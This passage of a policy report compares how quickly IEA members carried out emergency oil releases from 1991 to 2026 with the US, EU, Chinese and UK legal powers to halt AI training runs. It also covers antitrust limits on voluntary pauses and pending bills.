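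Review before an emergency would be an even better way to test whether the law itself is valid. In France, sixty deputies or sixty senators can send a bill to the Constitutional Council after parliament passes it but before it becomes law. American federal courts cannot give this kind of advice, and as the Texas case shows, they may turn away even a state that objects to a standby rule before anyone has used it. The first court to rule on such a law may therefore have to do so during the emergency, at the request of a company that has just received an order.

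## How fast governments carried out joint oil releases, 1991 to 2026

IEA members have released emergency oil together six times. These collective actions are the best evidence of how quickly standby laws work. Most began within days or weeks but took much longer to finish. In 2026, oil left US storage caverns nine days after the decision, but almost nine months later members still had deliveries scheduled for December and January.

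### The six collective actions

The table uses American figures where no total for all members is available. Volumes are in millions of barrels.

| Action | Decision | Pledged | First oil | End | Delivered or sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gulf War | January 11, in effect January 17 | 2.5 a day | US: after bids on January 28 | US: 45-day delivery period | US: 17.2 |
| 2005, Hurricane Katrina | September 2 | 60 | Unclear | Planned to take 30 days | US: 11.0 |
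| 2011, Libya | June 23 | 60 | July 23 | September 15 | US: 30.6 |
| 2022, Ukraine, first | March 1 | 60, later 62.7 | March | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2022, Ukraine, second | April 1 | 120 | Releases already under way | Planned for October | US: 180, of which about 60 counted towards the pledge |
| 2026, Iran | March 11 | 400, later 426 | Asia Oceania from mid-March, US on March 20 | Unfinished, with EU deliveries due until the end of January 2027 | About 325 by early October |

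The 1991 release shows how quickly a prepared government can act. IEA members agreed on a contingency plan on January 11, and the agency put it into effect on January 17, as the air war against Iraq began. The U.S. Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* records that the department issued its sale notice less than 12 hours after President George H. W. Bush authorised a drawdown of 33.75 million barrels. The department had practised with a test sale the previous October. According to the department, 26 companies made offers on January 28. But it sold 17.2 million barrels, about half of what it had offered, according to *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Historical Oil Sales and Exchanges* (2012).

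Demand for the oil was weaker still in 2005. President George W. Bush found that a severe supply interruption existed and offered 30 million barrels, of which the U.S. Department of Energy sold 11 million. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita had damaged refineries as well as rigs and pipelines, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, and refineries that were shut down did not need crude. The Department of Energy also approved loans of roughly 13.2 million barrels to refineries that were still running but had lost their supply, though they did not take all of it.

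In 2011 governments were slow to decide. According to Clayton (2012), unrest in Libya had kept an estimated 132 million barrels off the market over six months by the time the IEA announced a release on June 23. Twelve members contributed about 60 million barrels. The release began a month after the announcement and lasted until September 15. This time American buyers took slightly more than the 30 million barrels that President Obama had told the department to offer.

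In response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, IEA members agreed on March 1, 2022, to release 60 million barrels, and within days the IEA had commitments for 61.7 million. On April 1 they agreed to release another 120 million over six months. The United States was to supply about half of this, but S&P Global (2022) reported that the US share was part of a 180-million-barrel drawdown Washington had announced the day before. A government's pledge to a joint release can therefore include oil it had already decided to release.

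### Nine days to the first American cargo

In March 2026 the war with Iran disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose to nearly $120 a barrel on March 9, then fell below $90 after President Trump called the war "very complete". On March 10 the leaders of the G7 group of large economies said they were ready to release oil but did not yet think it necessary, according to Semafor's *G7 leaders agree not to release oil reserves* (2026). On March 11 all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, although their legal powers had not changed since the day before.

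By March 15 members had told the IEA (2026) how they would contribute about 412 million barrels:

| Region | Government stocks | Company stocks | Other | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 172.2 | None | 23.6 | End of March |
| Asia Oceania | 66.8 | 41.8 | None | Immediately |
| Europe | 32.7 | 74.8 | None | End of March |

"Government stocks" include oil that specialised agencies hold, such as Germany's EBV. Europe relied on companies for about 70 percent of its contribution, while the United States used only the government's own oil.

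A few days later, the IEA (2026) published a list of pledges from 30 countries, totalling 426 million barrels. About 280 million were to come from government stocks, 119 million from company stocks and 28 million from higher production in Canada and Mexico, though the IEA warned that this split could still change. The production increase is the hardest part to attribute to the agreement, since high prices already give producers good reason to pump more.

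The American share was 172 million barrels. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) estimated that delivery would take about 120 days at planned pumping rates, which works out to about 1.4 million barrels a day.

Trump authorised the release, but the department lent the oil through exchanges instead of selling it in a drawdown, so it did not need the presidential finding that the 2005 and 2011 sales had relied on. Avoiding the finding probably saved very little time, because in 1991 the department had published its sale notice within 12 hours of the President's authorisation. Repayment in oil was a bigger advantage, because Congress had authorised only $171 million for refilling the reserve the previous year, according to Semafor. At $90 a barrel, that would buy about 1.9 million barrels, roughly 1 percent of the planned release.

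The Department of Energy offered the first 86 million barrels on March 13 and gave companies until March 17 to bid. On March 20 it awarded contracts for 45.2 million barrels, and the first oil moved the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026). The companies agreed to return 55 million barrels, about 22 percent more than they borrowed.

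The department therefore found borrowers for just over half of the oil it first offered. It did not say in the announcement whether companies had bid for too little oil or offered premiums that it rejected. Either way, it had the power to lend the other 41 million barrels but had not yet found borrowers on terms it accepted.

### Later American offers

At the planned pace, the United States would have finished in mid-July. By September 29 it had made five offers and awarded just over 133 million barrels. It then invited bids for up to 40 million more, for delivery in November and December, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026).

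On October 29, 232 days after the IEA decision, the department awarded contracts for the last of the oil, more than 40 million barrels, including some left over from earlier offers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) announced that this completed the American commitment. The contracts were complete, but much of that oil was still in the caverns. The last of it was scheduled to move in December, more than five months later than first planned.

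On November 3, the department lent 300,000 barrels from the heating-oil reserve that Congress created in 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from Northeast Home Heating Oil Reserve* (2026). This loan was not part of the 172 million barrels.

Under the exchange contracts, companies must return more than 216 million barrels, including an average premium of about 26 percent, beginning in early 2027. The reserve will be very low until they do. It held about 415 million barrels in March and 284 million in October, and was expected to fall to roughly 243 million after the last barrels left, according to *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026).

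That is below the 252.4-million-barrel floor for a limited drawdown, so if the reserve falls that far, the President cannot order one until borrowers return enough oil. The floor does not apply to loans or full emergency sales.

### Washington's complaint and Europe's answer

When the Energy Department announced the September offer, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the United States and Japan were delivering, but that several European countries had released "only a fraction" of what they had pledged. His criticism had merit, but the United States was also late and had not yet found borrowers for about 39 million of its barrels.

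Diesel was the more urgent problem by then. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and helped push diesel to record prices in many countries. *US pressures Europe to release diesel reserves ‘immediately’ to tame prices* (Cooban and Ziady, 2026) reported that the United States had told Europe to use its diesel stocks or face a possible ban on American exports of the fuel. On October 2 the G7 leaders agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel to come in the first 20 days.

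The IEA's members met on October 7 and supported finishing the March releases "as soon as possible", with priority for diesel. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026) reported that, by the IEA's count, about 325 million barrels had been released and about 100 million remained. These figures fit the 426 million barrels that members had pledged, whereas the original figure of 400 million would have left only 75 million.

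Most of the G7's 100 million barrels was therefore not new. *G7's 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) cites a document, seen by Euronews, that described the aim as completing the March release. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) also reported that analysts and some governments doubted that the full 100 million barrels were new.

European officials responded in an internal EU paper from the same day. 杨 (Yang), in *1亿桶大缩水*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays reports that EU countries had released about half of their March pledges. Officials broadly agreed that any further release should stay within those pledges, and some wanted the IEA to assess the effect on the market first. No EU country firmly promised extra diesel within the G7's 20 days, though France and Italy were considering exceeding their March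 volumes. European officials considered prices painful but did not think fuel was about to run out.

On October 11 IEA director Fatih Birol wrote to members, including those that had already met their pledges, asking them to consider releasing more diesel. On October 29 twelve EU countries promised to release 42.6 million barrels by the end of January 2027, including 20.5 million of diesel, according to AFP's *European nations to release 42.6m barrels of oil*. The twelve countries included Germany, France and Italy.

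According to the March list, these twelve countries had pledged about 58 million barrels. If everything they promised in October was left over from March, they had released little more than a quarter of their pledges. EU members together had pledged about 92 million barrels, of which about 46 million were outstanding by the EU's estimate. The twelve would account for nearly all of that, so most of the other EU members would have nearly finished. Wright's "fraction" and the EU's "half" could therefore both be correct. This is a rough estimate, since some of the October volume may have been in addition to the March pledges.

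### What caused the delays

Legal steps took little time in 2026. The United States made its first offer two days after the IEA decision, and Germany's release order was in force after eight days. Even if every European government needed until the end of March for its legal procedures, they would have taken up about 20 days of an action due to last almost eleven months.

However, the German order permitted the release of only 600,000 tonnes, or about 4.4 million barrels, of the 19.5 million barrels Germany had pledged. EBV could not release the rest under the same order, but the minister could sign another within days. The low figure therefore reflects a decision about how much to release rather than a legal obstacle.

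Logistics explain the original American timetable but not most of the overrun. The department based its 120-day estimate on the rate at which it planned to pump oil out of the caverns, and at that rate all 172 million barrels should have left the reserve by July. Physical limits may have mattered more later. Wright warned that draining the reserve too far could damage the salt caverns, according to Occhino, and GAO described problems with the ageing site. These problems justify caution with the last barrels, but they do not explain why the department placed only half of its first offer when the reserve held 415 million barrels.

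The type of oil also mattered. About 70 percent of the March pledges were crude, which was useful when tankers could not leave the Gulf. By October, damaged refineries were part of the problem, and more crude could do little for hauliers who needed diesel. Members still held more than 200 million barrels of diesel in public stocks. Countries with diesel could help quickly, but those with only crude had to find a refinery with spare capacity.

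Prices and weak demand are hard to separate, because companies decide how much oil to take at a given price. An American borrower in 2026 had to promise about five barrels in return for every four it took, a bad deal unless oil became much cheaper before repayment. The department could probably have placed more oil in March by accepting a lower premium, but the reserve would have been smaller later. Easy terms are not enough if companies don't want the fuel. French loans cost much less, yet few distributors had asked for one by early April.

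American buyers have often taken only part of the oil offered in joint releases. They took 51 percent in 1991, 37 percent in 2005 and 53 percent of the first offer in 2026. They took all of it only in 2011. A visible offer can still calm traders and lower prices even if few companies accept it, but a government that counts every barrel offered as released will exaggerate the supply it has added.

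Political choice probably explains more of Europe's delay than law does. The IEA can coordinate a release, but national leaders control the oil, according to Euronews' *Who controls Europe's emergency oil* (2026). The plans the IEA published in March gave regional starting dates but no common finishing date, so a government could release oil slowly without missing a deadline.

Going slowly was defensible because emergency stocks are meant to protect against fuel shortages, and a country that sells its diesel in October to lower prices will not have it in January if the war gets worse. Dan Jorgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, said on October 29 that he did not expect a problem with security of supply "as such", though he accepted that this might not matter to people struggling with their bills.

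That reasoning would have been stronger before the governments made their pledges. In March they had agreed to supply a stated amount during the largest disruption in the history of the oil market, and other members had drawn down their own stocks expecting everyone to contribute. Completing the pledges in October would have used about 100 million of the 1.1 billion barrels that members still had in public stocks. The twelve governments finally gave a delivery date because the United States threatened to restrict diesel exports, not because of any penalty in the IEA's rules.

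### Selling government oil and lowering company obligations

In 2022 the IEA explained that members sell or lend public stocks to the market, but release company stocks by lowering the minimum that companies must hold by law. Companies may then sell the excess but don't have to, which makes a government's contribution harder to count.

Suppose a country requires its oil companies to hold 100 million barrels, and they hold 103 million to be safe. As its contribution to a collective action, the government lowers the requirement to 90 million. The companies may then sell up to 13 million barrels, or none. The government can report 10 million barrels released on the first day if it counts the change in the rule, but it may have nothing to report for months if it counts oil leaving the tanks.

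Whether the companies sell their oil depends mainly on what they expect to pay to replace it. A company that can sell a barrel for $110 today and arrange to buy one for $95 in six months makes $15, less its costs, by selling. If it expects to pay $120, it will keep the oil. The deadline for restoring stocks also matters, because a company with 60 days has less time to wait for a good price than one with a year.

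Even accurate figures can be hard to interpret. The changes reported in Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026) could mean that companies moved oil from the emergency category to the commercial one without selling it, but ordinary purchases of new oil would produce the same figures.

An order to sell can also fail, because nobody has to buy. But a government that owns the oil can lower its price, or ask for a smaller premium, until someone takes it. A government that has only lowered the minimum stock a company must hold does not control whether the company offers the oil or at what price.

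The European record in 2026 gives this argument only limited support. Seven EU countries planned to use public stocks alone, and two of them, Germany and Denmark, were among the twelve that still had oil to release in late October. Seven others planned to use company stocks alone, and five of them were among the twelve. The comparison reverses by volume because of Germany. The public-stock countries among the twelve had pledged about 21 million of their group's 33 million barrels, compared with about 15 million of 34 million for the company-stock countries. Both groups are small, and a country missing from the October statement may have finished or just declined to join.

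Company stocks are not necessarily slow to release, and Japan is the best example. About a third of its 80 million barrels was company oil, and Wright still named it as a country that was delivering. In Germany, a public body owned nearly all the oil, but the minister's first order covered less than a quarter of the pledge.

A government that relies on companies can reduce the uncertainty by combining the lower minimum with a duty to offer the freed oil for sale by a stated date. Companies would then have a stronger claim to compensation, particularly if they had to sell below replacement cost. The Dutch act of 1979 already gave a minister powers of this kind through delivery orders and paid requisition.

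## Powers governments already hold over AI training

No major AI power has a statute written to stop a training run, whereas a minister who wants an oil company to release stocks can usually rely on a statute about oil. Officials who wanted to stop a training run now would have to use a power meant for something else. Britain and China have emergency laws that are probably broad enough. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has several laws that come close, but none clearly fits. The European Union can keep a model off its market but cannot stop anyone from training it.

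The hardest case for American law is also the most ordinary one, in which a US company trains a model in its own data centre in Texas, with American staff and chips it has already paid for.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

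The Texas run fits neither condition well. Any danger from the model would start in Texas. The President could point instead to a foreign rival's programme, or to the risk that foreign spies will steal the model, but he would still need a foreign interest in the property. The Department of Justice concluded in 1982 that the act cannot regulate purely domestic transactions and probably does not cover property in the United States that an American company wholly owns. Its analysis concerned oil, but the reasoning applies equally to chips.

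Government lawyers would look for a foreign interest and might find one. The department read "interest" broadly enough to include contract rights and contingent royalties. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an American charity because the intended beneficiaries were foreigners. Many AI developers have foreign investors. However, a shareholder does not normally own a company's machines, and if one foreign shareholder were enough to create a foreign interest, IEEPA would cover most large American companies. That would be hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to exclude domestic transactions.

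IEEPA is much more useful when a foreign customer rents American chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it for a plan to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. A president could plausibly ban such rentals.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), is less of an obstacle to a halt than it might seem. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that IEEPA's list of powers does not include taxing. A halt is a prohibition, and "prohibit" is on the list. The greater risk comes from a part of the opinion that only three justices joined. They wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and they counted it against the President that nobody had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A company ordered to stop its research at home would argue that nobody had used it for halts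 either. Three other justices in the majority thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. Under that approach, authority to halt the Texas run would again depend on the foreign interest that IEEPA requires.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) applies even when no foreign interest is involved. Title I lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can tell a company to stop making an item or forbid it to use particular facilities. Taken alone, that wording would cover an order to switch off a training cluster.

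The problem is that Congress meant allocation to get scarce goods to those who need them for national defense. To control the civilian market for a material, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Advanced chips may well be scarce, but it would be odd for the President to declare that the military needs them and then order everyone to leave them idle.

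Diverting the chips would be easier to defend. The government could place a priority order for the data centre's capacity and use it for defense work, forcing the training run to wait. If the run used 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, reserving them for 30 days would cost $144 million. The developer might move the run to another data centre unless the government reserved capacity there too.

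Officials could not take over the building under the DPA. Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying an order is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government could also ask a court for an injunction.

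The power to demand information has a firmer legal basis. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one while the power is in force. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the DPA did not authorise some of the order's provisions, and points out that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply problems. This argument is weaker against a reporting requirement than against an order to stop work.

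The legal publication Lawfare made a similar distinction in early 2026, when the federal government threatened to use the DPA in a dispute over an AI company's safety guardrails. Its analysis, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted in part, held that whether the DPA applies depends on what the government demands, and that the act's main powers were "designed for steel mills and tank factories".

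Presidents have stretched the phrase "national defense". Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, which the Energy Department justified with a presidential determination that gas capacity was critical to defense operations. This is weak evidence that courts would accept a halt to AI training, because a company that receives money has no reason to sue.

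### Six days from expiry

Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and also from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all of the Gulf War's air and ground campaigns. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the latest expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The President signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

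On December 5, 2026, the powers to issue priority orders and demand reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA) were six days from expiring. A pending bill would extend them for five years. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably place new orders under existing ones. A halt order to a company without an existing priority contract would have no basis in the DPA during a lapse.

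The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections of the Act that are permanent. One of them covers voluntary agreements between companies, and it could protect companies from antitrust suits if they agree to pause AI training.

### Export controls and private pressure

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of chips and technology. One of its stated purposes is to fulfil the country's "declared international obligations", wording it took from the 1979 act that the Justice Department examined. The 2018 act would suit a coordinated halt because the United States could use it to refuse chips to a country that broke the agreement.

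US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the Commerce Department could require licences for a laboratory's foreign engineers. This would slow down a company with many such employees, but the company could keep training models with its other staff. Export law does not let the department turn off chips located in the United States.

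The Trump administration has had more effect through pressure than through formal orders. In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet that same month the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

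The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the resulting framework is voluntary "in name only". The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Heath (2026) criticises the June order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid accountability in the courts.

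These measures concerned the release and use of models, not their training. Still, a call from the White House might delay a training run faster than any statute could, because developers depend on the government for contracts and export licences. But a company can refuse, or quietly resume training later. Other countries would also have little reason to rely on an arrangement whose terms they could not read.

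### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose what they do, but none gives an official the power to stop a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

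New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets similar duties, shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

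California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a company that broke a promise in its framework to pause at a certain danger level could face a penalty. This gives the state some influence over training, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, explains that a president generally cannot override state laws by decree and that the order did not claim to. The reports these state laws require could therefore help federal officials decide when to act, even if the DPA's reporting power lapses.

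### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 training operations, the level at which the act presumes "systemic risk". Developers plan their computing long in advance, so the Commission can learn of a training run before it finishes.

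The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information. A panel of scientific experts can also alert it to a risk.
2. If the information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code.
3. It can request measures to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" and accept binding commitments from the provider.
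4. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after hearing its side.

A provider that ignores a "request" therefore risks a heavy fine, which could be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can tell a company not to sell the finished model in Europe, and the prospect of losing European customers may persuade the company not to start training. It cannot order a training run to stop, whether the computers are in Texas or in Finland. The act also sets no deadline for the steps, so a run of two or three months could easily finish before they are complete. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, which would have to use their own laws.

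### China's broader powers

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a provider's service and demand information about its training data and algorithms. Like the European act, they mainly concern what reaches the public. They exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, goes further by letting the government in charge ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm after a natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency. These powers would cover a training run that had already caused a serious accident reasonably well. They would be harder to apply to a run that only might cause one, though a Chinese company would have little chance of persuading a court to overrule a national decision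 to do so.

Chinese regulators can also move quickly without declaring an emergency. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after the company listed its shares in New York, citing its handling of personal data. Although the order only stopped new downloads, a government that can do this to one of the country's largest technology companies could probably make a developer stop training, whatever the exact legal ground. But foreign partners in an international agreement would find it hard to tell what the government had ordered, or when it had quietly withdrawn the order.

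New legislation may clarify the formal powers. China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That life cycle would normally include training, but the announcement did not itself create a power to stop training.

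### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain has no AI statute of this kind, and its AI Security Institute tests models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. In an emergency, however, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, which it can use to ban specified activities or take property.

The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and it must be happening or about to happen. The regulations must be proportionate to the danger and urgently needed because existing law is inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

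This is the clearest lawful route to a halt in any of the four jurisdictions. But it is hard to show that an emergency is "about to happen" when experts dispute a model's dangers. Ministers relied on other laws even in the COVID-19 pandemic. The regulations also apply only in the United Kingdom, so an order to Google DeepMind's London offices would not by itself switch off chips in the United States.

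### Could developers agree to pause on their own?

A voluntary pause would avoid these problems, but antitrust law is an obstacle. A company can stop training on its own, but competitors that agree to stop together are agreeing to limit output or innovation, which American law usually treats as a serious violation.

A safety motive is a poor defense against an antitrust charge. American engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Antitrust authorities have also challenged agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.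 The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust.

Those carmakers were holding back a public benefit, whereas AI developers would say they were preventing a public harm. They might also argue that a short pause tied to an agreed safety test resembles an industry standard, which courts treat more leniently. These arguments are reasonable for a narrow agreement but much weaker for a general pause among the leading companies, which would protect their position and keep them from overtaking one another.

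Informal approval from Washington would not give companies antitrust immunity. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that only the procedure Congress had provided could have given them immunity. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to prosecute a planned agreement, but a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs. Companies can safely lobby together for a compulsory halt, and those that merely obey separate government orders have not made an agreement with each other.

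The best existing protection is section 708 of the DPA, the counterpart for national defense of section 252 in the oil statute. Its text appears in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. For an AI pause, the process would be:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programmes.
2. An official with delegated authority consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before consulting the companies, and obtains the Attorney General's approval.
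3. The companies negotiate under federal supervision much like that for the oil companies, normally after seven days' public notice.
4. The Attorney General finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The agreement can then last five years, and officials can renew it.

Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. The section also covers contract law in emergencies, which would matter to a developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date.

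It is uncertain whether a pause counts as helping to "provide for the national defense". In 1982 the section tied agreements to preparedness and the expansion of productive capacity, and a pause does the opposite of the latter. The current operative text omits those words, although the title still mentions expansion. Congress also used to deny the legal defense to energy agreements that carried out a treaty or a programme of international cooperation. That restriction would not obviously apply to AI, but a careful lawyer would want Congress to confirm that it does not.

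The process is also slow. Trump delegated the power to make these agreements for the COVID-19 response on March 27, 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect on August 17, almost five months later. The companies had wanted to supply more, which is much easier to agree on than giving up a lead in AI. A developer that declined to join would still be free to train.

### Would the emergency statutes be enough in a crisis?

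History partly supports the view that existing law would suffice. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he lost in the Supreme Court. The IEEPA tariffs lasted about a year because lower courts that found them unlawful put their own rulings on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Few judges would want to order computers restarted right away if there were credible evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster, and the government might need only a few weeks' delay.

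Courts sometimes act at once. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok hours before it was due to take effect, partly because IEEPA does not let presidents restrict the exchange of informational materials. Developers would argue the same about model weights, and might add a free-speech claim. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. These arguments are stronger against a ban on publishing a model than against an order to stop training one, because running a data centre looks less like speech.

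Other statutes, like the Defense Production Act (DPA), were written for purposes other than controlling AI training. The Federal Power Act, for example, lets the Energy Department order changes in electricity deliveries, but only in an emergency that concerns electricity. Anyone challenging the use of these statutes to control AI training could also cite bills now before Congress that would create such a power, and argue that their sponsors would not have thought them necessary if existing law already provided it.

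The United States could probably find some way to delay a single training run in a sudden crisis. A coordinated halt would be harder to sustain because it might last for months and cover many runs, most of which nobody could show to be dangerous individually. The government would have to defend its order long after the first shock had passed, and its partners would have to hope that American judges ruled slowly.

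The table applies the six questions to the laws that come closest to allowing a halt.

| | US: IEEPA | US: DPA allocation | EU: AI Act | China: Emergency Response Law | UK: Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | President | President or delegated officials | European Commission | Government in charge of the emergency | King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short |
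| On what finding? | National emergency with a substantially foreign threat | Scarce material, essential to national defense | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Disaster, accident or health emergency has occurred | Emergency is happening or about to happen, and existing law is inadequate |
| Over whom? | Anyone under US jurisdiction dealing in property with a foreign interest | Companies under US jurisdiction | Providers of models on the EU market | People and businesses affected by the emergency | People and businesses in the UK |
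| With what compulsion? | Prohibition, with up to 20 years in prison | Stop or diversion orders, with up to a year in prison | Market restriction or recall, with fines up to 3 percent of turnover | Closure of premises, bans on using equipment | Bans and requisition, with up to three months in prison |
| How soon? | Same day | Same day, once officials have made the findings | No deadline | At once | At once |
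| Until when? | One year, renewable | Power expires December 11, 2026, unless renewed | No expiry date | Until the danger is under control | Seven days without Parliament's approval, 30 days with it, then new regulations |
| Could it stop a purely domestic run? | Unlikely | Arguable | No, only the model's sale | Probably | Yes, if the danger is serious and imminent |

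## Bills and treaty drafts that would create a power to halt training, 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had drafted several bills that would let federal officials stop a dangerous AI model, in some cases while it was still in training. Congress had passed none of them. Researchers outside government have proposed international agreements under which countries would limit or pause training together. These treaty drafts depend on each country having the power to order a halt under its own law, but none of the US bills appears to let an official order one simply because an international body has called for it.

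Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect Democrats to control the next Congress. That should help the bills, which mostly have Democratic sponsors, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto them.

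### Testing and data centres

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Officials would also draw up options for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The U.S. Senate text mentions nationalization as one option but gives officials no power to carry out any of them. Officials would send Congress a recommendation for a permanent framework within 360 days, and a halt to training would need a second statute.

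In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would restrict the supply of computing power in later years, but companies could still use their existing data centres for any training run.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, outside assessments and incident reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, according to a guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according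 to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

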